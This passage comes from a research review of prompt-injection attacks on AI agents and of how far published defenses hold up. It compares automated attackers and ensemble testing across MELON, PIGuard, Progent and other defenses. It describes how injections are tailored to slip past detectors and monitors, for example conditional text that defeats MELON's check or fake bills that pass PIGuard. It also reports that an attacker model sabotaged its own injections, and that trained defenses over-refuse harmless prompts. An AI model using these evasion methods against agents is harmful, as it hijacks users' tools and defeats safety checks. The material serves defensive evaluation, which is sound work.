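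The finding that the defenses are broken still holds, since anyone can inspect a successful injection. The results are less certain for defenses that partly held. The 49% for PIGuard with GPT-5 Mini could reflect real resistance or a search that stopped too soon. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would also give a high ASR against GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

### What knowledge of the defense added

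The attack success rate against MELON rose from 76% to 95% once the search used knowledge of how the defense worked. Few other results separate the effect of general search from the effect of tailoring the attack to the defense. MELON runs the agent normally and records its tool calls, then runs it again on the same tool results with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize them. If the second run makes any of the same calls, the instruction for that call presumably came from the tool results and not from the user, so MELON reports an injection.

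In this test, with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the uninformed search happened to find injections that worked in the normal run but not in the summarizing run. Once the team gave it MELON's paper and implementation, the search quickly produced injections with a condition meant to keep the agent from carrying out the attack while summarizing.

General search therefore accounted for most of the success, but the 19 percentage points added by knowledge of the defense greatly change how useful MELON appears. The same search broke every case when Llama 3.3 had no defense. MELON protects 24% of the cases against the uninformed search and 5% against the informed one. An ensemble that excluded knowledge of the defense would have shown that MELON is weak but overstated its benefit almost fivefold.

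Zhan and colleagues also measured what tailoring added, for the two defenses meant specifically to stop optimized strings:

| Defense | Agent | ASR, string optimized with no defense in place | ASR, tailored string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama | 8% | 54% |

These gains look larger than MELON's, but they are measured against a weaker baseline. Zhan and colleagues took the untailored strings from an attack on the undefended agent and replayed them against the defense. A fixed procedure would have run its search on the defended agent and might have achieved some of the gain without tailoring. The MELON baseline came from a search on the defended agent, so it better indicates what an ensemble would miss, though it covers only one defense and one model.

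The strings made for each defense were also tested against all the others. In most cases, a defense was most vulnerable to the strings optimized against it. This is strong evidence against replaying a static set of strings, but it does not show whether the tester also has to change the method.

### People and the automated search

The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common, each combining a user task, an attacker's goal, a model and a defense. Contestants collectively broke all 29, while the search broke 69% of them with 800 attempts at each.

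The comparison favours the human contestants, because as many as 500 of them could work on a scenario while the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75% of them, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search. One run of the search was therefore about as good as a strong contestant, but much worse than all the contestants combined.

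The contestants did not know that a defense might be in place, and the organizers hid the models' names, so the contestants' advantage can't have come from studying the defense's design. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls live, and among so many people somebody usually had an idea that worked. Some of the scenarios that the search missed may therefore have needed only more varied attempts, which a better ensemble could supply, rather than a defense-specific attack.

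The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defense because it depends on who took part and how often they tried. In one challenge, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with PromptGuard, but 9.3% succeeded without it. The detector is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack.

### Letting the attacker react

The re-attacks all combined several advantages over the original tests, including more attempts, better algorithms and feedback from the target. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tried to measure the effect of feedback alone. They ran 21 scenarios on models with no published defense added. Each gives the model a job, such as reviewing a paper or processing an invoice, and the attacker controls part of the text. A program then checks whether the answer contains what the attacker wanted. The models have no real tools, so a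 successful attack produces a bad answer rather than a harmful action.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started each round afresh. After one round, the attack success rate was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, it was 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively.

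These figures don't show that reacting helped, because making 15 attempts instead of one could also raise the success rate. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed in about 14% of contests, close to the result for Gemini. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control that kept the 15-attempt limit and changed only whether attackers could see earlier attempts and replies. Attackers who could see them won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers who couldn't won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful, because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired. The control covers only three scenarios, but even without the doubtful wins, the gap of 11 to 0 is too large to attribute to chance.

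The team then replayed the input sequences from 62 successful contests unchanged, three times against each model. The sequences worked again in 67.2% of trials on the model they came from and in 11.8% on the other two. Transfer between models also depended heavily on direction. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. The results of a static attack set would thus depend on which models its attacks came from, and would favour the others. A fixed procedure that adapts its attacks to each target avoids this.

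Its results still depend on the choice of attacker model. As attacker, Opus won 53 of its 315 contests, Gemini won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. With GPT-5.4 as the only attacker, the ASR against Gemini was 6.7%, the same as against GPT-5.4 itself. With Gemini as the only attacker, the ASR against Gemini was 22.9%, more than three times the ASR against either of the other two models. Pooling all three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, though it also used three times as many contests. An ensemble could include several attacker models for the same reason that AutoAttack includes several algorithms.

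### Attacks on defenses outside the model

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar defenses because attacks on them were certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They recommend testing such defenses on tasks where the agent's next step has to depend on what it reads.

Some groups have looked for weaknesses in these more elaborate systems. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, ran a range of defense systems through existing benchmarks, examined the cases where injections got through, and designed three attacks around the causes:

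- One disguises the attacker's goal as a use of tools that the defense already permits. It raised the ASR against specific systems up to fourfold.
- Another exploits errors by the language model that checks the agent's actions. It raised the ASR nearly fivefold.
- The last gets malicious text past the barrier meant to isolate it, and it uncovered a previously unknown vulnerability in one system.

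These defense-specific attacks came from examining failures rather than from a longer search, and nothing in a frozen search would have directed it at a particular barrier. The multiples alone are a poor measure of how weak the systems are, since a fourfold rise in ASR could be from 2% to 8% or from 20% to 80%.

Ji and colleagues nevertheless defend testing with simple template injections, arguing that real attackers usually have little computing power and know little about the system they are attacking. The median of 13 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that attackers may not need much computing power. But the search had access to the agent's output after every attempt, while someone who plants text on a web page may never learn what the agent did with it.

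Narisetty and colleagues carried out a defense-specific attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them and can loosen them after reading tool results. The team aimed at that model with a planted text that presented the harmful step as routine and already approved. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the rule writer, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites. The table gives the average ASR over three runs, with one attempt per case in each run:

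| Suite | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, defense-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly stopped most of the standard injections. Its resistance to the tailored attack is much weaker evidence of its security, because that attack was less successful on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think the tailored attack's calmer wording, meant to reassure the rule writer, made it less persuasive to the agent. Taking the more successful attack in each suite, as an ensemble roughly would, gives an average success rate of 4.8%. The Workspace results provide no evidence about Progent, since the agent resisted every injection there without it.

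Progent also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its authors' company builds security tools on the same principle. The authors say the result is consistent with rules outside the model being harder to beat than defenses inside it, but does not establish this. They tried only one handwritten attack text and did not search for stronger ones. They also did not test whether an attacker could succeed using only the tool calls that the rules allow, which they name as their next experiment.

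## Comparisons of general-purpose injection attackers

Most studies that re-attacked published defenses picked one or two searches for each defense. A fixed ensemble must instead choose its attacks in advance. Those attacks must run on any agent without changes, and each must break cases that the others miss, or it only adds compute. Several general-purpose attackers now exist, and three 2026 studies compare them.

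### Gradient search against written injections

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, David Hofer, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr compared two methods developed for jailbreaking. GCG, the gradient method for text, needs the target's weights, while TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) needs only the target's replies. In TAP, an attacker model writes several injections and a second model rates the agent's response to each from 1 to 10. The attacker model then writes variations on the highest-rated injections, and the process repeats.

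They used 80 AgentDojo cases, made from five user tasks and four attacker goals in each of the four suites. GCG ran for 800 steps, adjusting 15 tokens before the attacker's goal and 15 after it. It tested 256 candidates per step, or about 205,000 in total. TAP ran for five rounds and kept at most eight injections per round, so by its settings it tested only around a hundred. Each method also had a "universal" version, which used 18 training cases to look for one wrapper that would work with any goal placed inside it.

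The table gives the average ASR over four separate searches per case (or per wrapper), with six replays of each resulting injection. Qwen3-4B is a small open model. GCG can't run on GPT-5, so its GPT-5 figures come from replaying strings optimized on open models.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B, one text per case | Qwen3-4B, reusable wrapper | GPT-5, one text per case | GPT-5, reusable wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
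| GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| TAP, with GPT-5 as attacker | 44.6% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| TAP, with GPT-5-mini as attacker | 36.6% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |

Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's poor results to unstable optimization. To test how much the gradient helped, they chose which tokens to try at random instead and left everything else the same. On two suites, the random version had a slightly higher ASR, about 33% against 25%, so the gradient did almost nothing to guide the search. GCG still needed the model's weights and took about 1.5 hours per case, against 0.6 for TAP.

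GCG also optimizes an indirect objective, the probability that the agent begins its reply by agreeing to do what the attacker wants, because targeting the exact tool call worked worse. An agent can agree and then call the tool with the wrong arguments, or not call it at all.

TAP's advantage over GCG depended partly on having GPT-5 write the injections. With the weaker attacker model, TAP's reusable wrapper did much worse than GCG's on Qwen3-4B (10.7% against 24.1%, last row of the table).

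An attacker model can also refuse to attack. Early in the project, GPT-5-mini wrote some injections that warned the agent it was under attack. It returned nothing usable in 37% of failed searches and a written refusal in another 10%. Better instructions cut the combined share from about 47% to 23%. If the maker of a leaderboard's attacker model tightened the model's safety training, every agent on the leaderboard would appear to become more secure. Maintainers would need to record refusals and use a model version that nobody can change.

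Despite its weaknesses, GCG might be worth including for open models, because its reusable wrapper matched or beat TAP's in the Workspace suite. Replaying its strings on commercial agents is less promising. Strings optimized on Qwen3-4B worked in 22% to 36% of runs on larger Qwen models, but in less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The success metric mattered about as much as the choice of attack. Against GPT-5, TAP's reusable wrapper had an ASR of 4.7% but broke 30% of the cases at least once across the four searches. The version that wrote a separate text for each case had nearly the same ASR (4.5%) but broke about 14% of the cases. The wrapper would therefore rank far ahead in an ensemble where any success counts as breaking the case.

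### AutoDojo's search

AutoDojo comes closest to an attack that could be frozen as it stands. It works on one attacker goal and one planting spot at a time, such as getting a payment to the attacker through a bill that the agent will read. It improves its injections using only a count of the user requests they hijacked, which a real attacker in this example could work out from the payments that arrive.

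The starting texts come from AgentDojo's built-in attack and from two earlier attackers, TopicAttack and RL-Hammer. In each of six rounds, a language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) reads the five best-scoring injections so far, suggests what kind of defense might be active, and changes a high-scoring injection or combines two. It chooses from general approaches, such as plain commands, ordinary prose, or an entry that looks like the rest of the document. If an approach stops improving, the model has to switch to another.

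The choice of model matters less here than it did for TAP. Against one filter, PIGuard, the ASR was 28.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 26.2% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash and 24.9% with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. More rounds raised the ASR only slowly, from 26.0% after two to 30.8% after twelve.

### Results on ten defenses

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on 389 cases from the Banking, Slack and Travel suites. They left out Workspace because its documents are long and in 52.9% of its cases the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. These are the results for agents built on GPT-4o-mini:

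| Defense | What it does | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, built-in attack | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Warns the agent before each tool result | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks where each tool result begins and ends | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier that deletes suspicious sentences | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
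| PIGuard | Same | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Same | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Language model that removes planted instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against rules | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans the tool calls first and checks later ones against the plan | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | Plans from the user's request and tracks where data came from | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
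| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values that came from untrusted text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The largest corrections are for the filters. PIGuard looked perfect against the built-in attack and DataFilter looked good, but AutoDojo got past both in roughly a third of cases. In a banking example from Ma and colleagues, PIGuard deleted nearly all of the built-in text because it read like a command. AutoDojo's version was an ordinary-looking bill with the attacker's account as payee, so PIGuard deleted nothing and the agent paid the bill.

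Attacks rarely succeeded on stronger target models, even without a defense. An undefended agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of 0.3% against the built-in attack and 1.8% against AutoDojo, so its ASR was near zero with every defense, whether or not the defense worked.

The mix of user requests also affects the result. Some AgentDojo requests leave the action open, such as asking the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 54.2% of those cases, 31.1% of cases where the user named the action but not its details, and 17.3% where the user specified everything. Only 24 of the 389 cases are open-ended, so the first figure is uncertain, but Ma and colleagues found the same order in most of their other tests. An ensemble's maintainers would therefore have to keep the user requests fixed along with the attacks, because a developer could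 otherwise lower an agent's ASR by testing it on more precise requests.

Ma and colleagues ran each test once and reported no margins of error. The jump for PIGuard, from none of 389 cases to about 109, is far too large to be due to chance. DRIFT's increase of 15 cases is weaker evidence.

### Why a search can score below its starting text

AutoDojo did worse than the built-in attack in five of the table's eleven rows. The gap was much wider on Gemini 2.5 Flash with Spotlighting, where the built-in attack succeeded in 54.5% of cases and AutoDojo in 36.2%, even though AutoDojo's starting points included the text of the built-in attack.

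Ma and colleagues give two explanations for this. First, the built-in text is a blunt command, which persuades an undefended agent better than AutoDojo's subtler texts do. Second, they don't let AutoDojo return a starting text, because they want to measure what newly written injections add. That rule is sensible for their research question, but a test built on it would make some weak defenses look better than a simple replay does.

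Running both attacks and counting a case as a success if either one works, as AutoAttack does, would solve the problem, because the combined ASR could not be lower than the built-in attack's.

The published results by suite show that this would sometimes change a conclusion. Against Progent, these are the numbers of cases that each attack broke, worked out from the percentages:

| Suite | Cases | Built-in attack | AutoDojo | Fewest that the two can have broken together | Most |
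|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 27 |
| Slack | 105 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| Travel | 140 | 15 | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| Total | 389 | 32 (8.2%) | 30 (7.7%) | 39 (10.0%) | 62 (15.9%) |

Against Progent, AutoDojo and the built-in attack do better on different suites, so together they must have broken at least 10.0% of the cases, even though AutoDojo seems to add nothing when only the totals are compared. Against PIGuard, the combined figure is exactly 28.0%, because the built-in attack broke none.

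### Four earlier attackers on the same budget

Ma and colleagues also ran four earlier attackers on GPT-4o-mini, giving each as many runs of the target agent as AutoDojo uses in six rounds:

- **TopicAttack** writes a fake conversation that drifts from the user's subject to the attacker's.
- **AgentVigil** repeatedly alters injection templates and follows the most successful lines with a tree search.
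- **RL-Hammer** and **PISmith** each train a small language model to write injections, using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when an injection works.

AutoDojo had the highest attack success rate (ASR) against every defense except DRIFT, though it tied with PISmith on ROPE. Against DataFilter, its ASR was 33.4%, while the best of the other four attackers reached 5.7%. With no defense, the figures were 52.4% and 23.1%. AutoDojo's lead was smaller against PIGuard, at 28.0% to 18.1%.

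The equal budget favored AutoDojo. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning need many examples before they become useful, and PISmith's published settings for AgentDojo amount to about 45,000 runs of the target. AutoDojo also started from texts that RL-Hammer and TopicAttack had produced. Ma and colleagues therefore repeated the test with RL-Hammer and PISmith trained to their own published schedules. Both did better against nearly every defense, PISmith by a lot, but AutoDojo remained ahead on eight defenses.

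None of the five searches matched the 58.6% that AgentDojo's built-in text achieved on the undefended agent in the equal-budget test. An ensemble should therefore include a few simple static texts, which take one attempt each.

### PIGuard at 28% and at 71%

Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 71% of cases against PIGuard, and AutoDojo in 28.0%. The two tests differed in at least three ways:

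- **Target.** Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their search broke in every case when it had no defense. AutoDojo broke undefended GPT-4o-mini in only 52.4%.
- **Feedback.** Their search could use the detector's verdict and confidence score. AutoDojo had only its count of hijacked requests.
- **Budget.** Their search had up to 800 attempts per case. AutoDojo writes six new injections.

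Ma and colleagues changed two of these. Doubling the rounds to twelve raised the ASR only to 30.8%. Giving AutoDojo the detector's scores and the reason for each failure lowered it to 23.4%, because the model then focused on evading the filter and wrote injections that the agent no longer followed. More information doesn't always help an attacker, although knowledge of MELON did help the search by Nasr and colleagues.

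The target model probably accounts for some of the remaining gap, and a budget much larger than twelve rounds may also contribute. Model names aren't a reliable guide to ASR. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo's ASR against PIGuard was only 4.6%. Results would be comparable only if every evaluation used the same targets, feedback and budget.

### AutoPI's sweep of a catalogue

AutoDojo searches for the most effective attacks. AutoPI also searches for as many different successful attacks as possible, using the PIAtlas catalogue, which AutoPI's developers, Stavros Damianakis and Konstantinos Psounis, compiled. They treat a language model's handling of text as six decisions, such as which source the text came from, and each of the catalogue's six classes interferes with one of them. The classes contain 34 techniques, divided into the 132 sub-techniques that AutoPI tries.

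In its sweep, AutoPI asks a language model for one short injection per sub-technique, giving it the definition, an example, the user's request and the attacker's goal. In its refinement phase it takes failed injections, adds a diagnosis of each failure, and asks for a different version in the same style. Damianakis and Psounis tested three combinations:

- The **sweep** tries the benchmark's built-in text and then every sub-technique, for at most 133 attempts per case.
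- The **full search** adds three refinements of each failed injection, for at most 529.
- **Seed refinement** skips the catalogue and rewrites the built-in text up to 600 times.

They compared these with AutoDojo and two attackers that prepare in advance, Climbing the Hill (CtH) and PIMiner. CtH trains a small model with reinforcement learning. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies instead of training a model.

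PIMiner's library is a set of text files, one per strategy. Each file contains a template, examples, known failures, and the models and tasks the strategy suits. For each new case, a language model picks the most relevant files, and a second model uses them to write an injection and revises it over a small number of attempts, such as ten. The second model can also use notes on cases it attacked earlier in the same run. At the end, another model updates the files. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier searches were weaker than trained attackers because they started from nothing on every case.

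A library like this suits a fixed ensemble, as maintainers could publish and freeze its files so that anyone could read what the attacker has learned. They would have to build it from cases that aren't used for testing, though, because PIMiner learns from benchmarks that testers also use. In AutoPI's comparison, the library came from 20 of the 41 cases in IPI Arena. The overlap doesn't seem to have helped PIMiner much, since it broke 7 of those 20 cases and 9 of the other 21.

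### Results at equal cost

Damianakis and Psounis gave every attacker about 51 GPU-hours, including training, to match what AutoPI's full search used on AgentDojo. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model. The technique counts come from a separate test in which the other attackers had larger budgets.

| Attacker | Attempts allowed per case | ASR, all four suites | ASR, without Workspace | Techniques with a success, of 34 | GPU-seconds per attempt, with training |
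|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in text | 1 | 10.4% | 24.6% | 5 | – |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 81.7% | 22 | 14.5 |
| CtH | 41 | 84.1% | 96.9% | 21 | at least 4.7 |
| AutoDojo | 104 | – | 62.2% | 21 | 2.9 |
| AutoPI, sweep | 133 | 24.4% | 50.8% | 26 | 0.6 |
| AutoPI, full search | 529 | 42.9% | 73.6% | 31 | 0.6 |
| AutoPI, seed refinement | 601 | 68.2% | 86.9% | 20 | 0.6 |

CtH is clearly the strongest single attacker here. It broke 42.6% of the cases on its first attempt, four times as many as the built-in text. The resources needed to train it are uncertain. Damianakis and Psounis estimated about 78 GPU-hours by measuring one of the three training stages on their own hardware, but the released CtH model was instead trained against paid commercial models, at a cost its developers don't report.

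AutoDojo ranks low even though it used about three times its share of the computing, so its 62.2% is generous. But its task is harder than AutoPI's, because AutoPI sees the user's request in each case and writes an injection for it, while AutoDojo is designed to write one text for several requests it doesn't know. AutoDojo therefore measures what an attacker could do by planting a single page for many visitors. An ensemble that included both would mix two kinds of attacker in its score, and the maintainers would have to say so or report them separately.

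Each AutoPI attempt uses few resources, but AutoPI isn't the most efficient way to break a case. Its seed refinement could make up to 601 attempts and still broke fewer cases than CtH did with 41. AutoPI's low resource use is most useful when the tester wants to try many different kinds of injection.

### Technique coverage

Technique coverage is the share of catalogued techniques that produced at least one successful injection. CtH broke about twice as many AgentDojo cases as AutoPI's full search, but it succeeded with 21 techniques and AutoPI with 31. More than 99% of CtH's successful injections contained a claim of authority, and 95% contained an argument that the agent was obliged to act. PIMiner's three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes.

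A high ASR achieved with a few techniques is little evidence of whether an agent resists the others, and an ensemble that omits the class of attack an agent is weakest against can only overstate that agent's robustness. Maintainers could use technique coverage to find what their ensemble is missing. Together, the attackers covered all 34 techniques, of which six worked only for AutoPI and three only for CtH, PIMiner or AutoDojo.

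Damianakis and Psounis wrote the catalogue, built the attacker that searches it, and proposed the measure that favors it, so they checked whether the result was circular. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful injection without being told which attacker wrote it, and a technique counted if two of the three named it. They also corrected for the number of successes, since more successes give an attacker more chances to cover a technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI's full search covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. The correction reduced AutoPI's lead over PIMiner from nine techniques to about two and a half.

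A check that didn't use the catalogue gave mixed results. It measured how varied the successful injections were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Across all the cases, PIMiner's injections were as varied as the full search's under one embedding model and more varied under another. Across only the cases that the built-in text hadn't already broken, the full search's injections were more varied under both models.

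Coverage also has a weakness as a score, because AutoPI stops at the first success on each case and may never try later techniques on the easier cases. If a technique is missing from the coverage, the agent may resist it or the search may have hardly tried it. Running every technique on every case would distinguish these explanations and give an ASR for each technique, but it would take much more compute.

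### Claude Haiku 5.5

Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer commercial model, the differences between the attackers almost disappeared. The test had 97 cases, with one randomly chosen attacker goal for each user task. AutoDojo could run on only 57 of them because it skips Workspace.

| Attacker | Attempts allowed per case | Cases broken, of 97 | Cases broken, of the 57 outside Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
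| Built-in text | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| PIMiner | 50 to 200 | 5 | 5 |
| CtH | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| AutoDojo | 30 | – | 4 |
| AutoPI, sweep | 133 | 5 | 5 |
| AutoPI, full search | 529 | 6 | 6 |
| AutoPI, seed refinement | 601 | 6 | 6 |

The paper's abstract reports that AutoPI had a 20% to 50% higher ASR than the other attackers on this target. AutoPI succeeded in 6 cases and the others in 4 or 5. Haiku's behavior varies between runs, so a second run could easily reverse a difference of one or two cases. The claim of up to 400% higher coverage is just as fragile, since it compares five classes with one and rests on the same few successes.

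A single replay of an old text broke four cases against Haiku, and hundreds of attempts by much more elaborate attackers broke only one or two more. Haiku may be robust, but the attackers also relied on fairly weak models. AutoPI, PIMiner and AutoDojo all used Qwen3.6-35B to write their injections, and CtH used a model with only four billion parameters.

The TAP experiments showed how much that can matter. Wang and colleagues also ran PIMiner as a set of Claude Code sessions and reported much higher success rates: it broke 40.0% of 30 AgentDojo cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 53.3% on GPT-5.1, with about ten attempts per case. Those targets were older, so these results don't conflict with the 5% on Haiku, but they leave open how much of the drop is due to Haiku and how much to the weaker attacker model. Running PIMiner on Haiku 5.5 with a stronger attacker model would help settle this.

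### How much an ensemble would add

Published totals are enough to calculate the limits of what an ensemble would achieve. Suppose that m attackers run on the same n cases, and let Bᵢ be the set of cases that attacker i breaks. Then

maxᵢ |Bᵢ| ≤ |B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₘ| ≤ min(n, Σᵢ |Bᵢ|).

The combined ASR equals the lower bound if the best attacker breaks every case that the others do, and the upper bound if no two attackers break the same case. On Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's full search broke 6 of the 97 cases, PIMiner 5 and CtH 5. Together they therefore broke between 6 and 16 cases, an ASR between 6.2% and 16.5%. If they broke 16, testing with AutoPI alone would understate the combined ASR by almost two-thirds.

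Another result in *AutoPI* suggests that the true figure is near the low end. The paper's embedding analysis excludes the four cases that the built-in text broke, which leaves the full search with two successes and every other attacker with at most one. If the analysis includes every remaining success, PIMiner and CtH each broke the same four cases plus one more, and the three attackers together broke between 6 and 8.

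That condition probably doesn't hold, though. Seed refinement broke six cases, so it should also have had two successes left, unless the analysis omitted one. An omission is possible because the researchers excluded injections that the labelling model's safety filter had blocked. The narrower range is therefore a reasonable guess, but 6 to 16 is safer.

Calculating the exact figure would require logs that list the cases by name for each attacker and mark which ones it broke. Damianakis and Psounis say that AutoPI records every attempt and that they release all its injections, so only the matching lists for PIMiner and CtH are needed. If the logs also gave the attempt number of each first success, anyone could calculate what an ensemble would have found with a smaller budget. AutoDojo's logs don't record individual attempts, so it could contribute only a final result.

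In one of the paper's few combined results, seed refinement broke 68.2% of the AgentDojo cases with Qwen3.6-35B, the full search broke 42.9%, and together they broke 70.6%. Adding the full search more than doubled the computation but broke only about 23 more of the 949 cases, because seed refinement had already broken roughly 94% of the cases that the full search broke. Most of the extra techniques that the full search discovered worked on cases that another method could also break.

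The gains were larger on IPI Arena, where the built-in AgentDojo text broke nothing:

- PIMiner broke 16 of the 41 cases, CtH 15 and AutoPI's full search 14.
- Two of AutoPI's 14 were cases that neither of the others had broken.
- The three attackers together therefore broke at least 18 cases (44%), against 16 (39%) for the best of them. The upper limit is 33.

AutoPI had the fewest successes of the three attackers, but it broke at least two cases that the others did not, so its lower ASR would be a poor reason to leave it out of an ensemble.

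Part of any such gain comes from extra compute, since three attackers at full budget use three times as much as one. A fair test compares an ensemble with its best member given the ensemble's whole budget. Extra attempts by a single attacker bring diminishing returns. On AgentDojo, CtH's success rate rose only from 84.1% to 87.4% when its attempts went from 41 to 100, and on IPI Arena, PIMiner found nothing new after attempt 44. A tester who stopped PIMiner there could give the remaining compute to another attacker without losing any of PIMiner's successes.

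## Evidence that defenses fit themselves to known injection attacks

Croce and Hein first ran AutoAttack on defenses whose developers had never seen it. An injection ensemble would have the same advantage only until its release, when developers could start training on its attacks or adjusting a defense until it passed. Meta-SecAlign's attack success rate rose from 2% on a replayed attack to 96% under a search, which suggests that a known test can make a defense look stronger than it is. But a search is also a stronger attack than a replay, so the result doesn't show whether Meta-SecAlign had learned the known attacks or was simply weak. Experiments that vary a defense's training attacks, or the way the test delivers an injection, come closer to distinguishing these explanations.

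### Defenses that react to position and wording

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, examined what defenses had learned by giving them harmless text. They took two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, and trained versions of each with StruQ and SecAlign, which teach a model to ignore planted instructions. The attacks in such training data often come late in the prompt. To see whether the models had learned to distrust late text in general, the team put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and scored the answers separately. These are the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects:

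| Model | Refused the first question | Refused the second question | Answered the second correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

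Many injections look like a second task added after the first, so the models were arguably applying what they had been taught. But they had learned a rule about where text appears, and an attacker can put an injection somewhere else.

Li and colleagues also tried 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override". ProtectAI's filter rejected 53.9% of them, against 13.8% of ordinary prompts, and the commercial filter LakeraGuard rejected 58.5%, against 9.1%. The words explain only part of these gaps, because the two sets of prompts differed in other ways too. When the team deleted the words from the 113 prompts, ProtectAI's rejections fell by 30 points and LakeraGuard's by only 11. These results support a smaller effect than the paper's conclusion that a single such word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. The models trained with StruQ and SecAlign were less affected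 than the filters. Their refusal rates on the 113 prompts were at most 12 points higher than those of their undefended versions.

These tests measured false refusals, so they don't show that any attack gets through, but they do show how a defense could pass a public test without detecting what makes an injection harmful. PIGuard showed this weakness when AutoDojo replaced a command with an ordinary-looking bill. Maintainers of an ensemble could add harmless look-alikes to their cases to expose a defense that rejects suspicious wording, even if it blocks every attack in the ensemble.

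### Training on a search's output

A developer who knows that handwritten attacks are too narrow might train on attacks found by search. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on Qwen3-4B in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They started with a set of static attacks and added injections that RL-Hammer had found to work on the model. Most of the additions were variations on two AgentDojo templates. They then tested the trained model on five templates kept out of the static set, with 420 cases for each. The attack success rate for one of them, from the InjecAgent benchmark, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

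*AutoPI* cites this rise as evidence that narrow training attacks produce narrow defenses, but it is weak evidence by itself. The 25.7% comes from the model before any defensive training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding RL-Hammer's attacks. The increase is about 21 of 420 cases, in one training run on one small model. The training also helped overall, lowering the average ASR over all five templates from 33.3% to 19.6%.

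It may have helped very little against unfamiliar attacks, though. RL-Hammer's injections had clustered on two of the five templates, whose ASRs before training were 27.4% and 41.9%. Since the InjecAgent template got 5 points worse, the other four must have improved by about 73 points in total to bring the average down to 19.6%. The two familiar templates could account for as many as 69 of those points, so the model may have learned to resist those two and almost nothing else.

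A search that rewrites its injections still worked after the training. The team ran a version of Nasr and colleagues' search, with up to 200 attempts per case, on 40 cases chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable to them. The search succeeded in 57.5% of the cases before training and 40.0% after. The trained model also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 49.5%, down from 61.9%.

### More successful attackers and more varied ones

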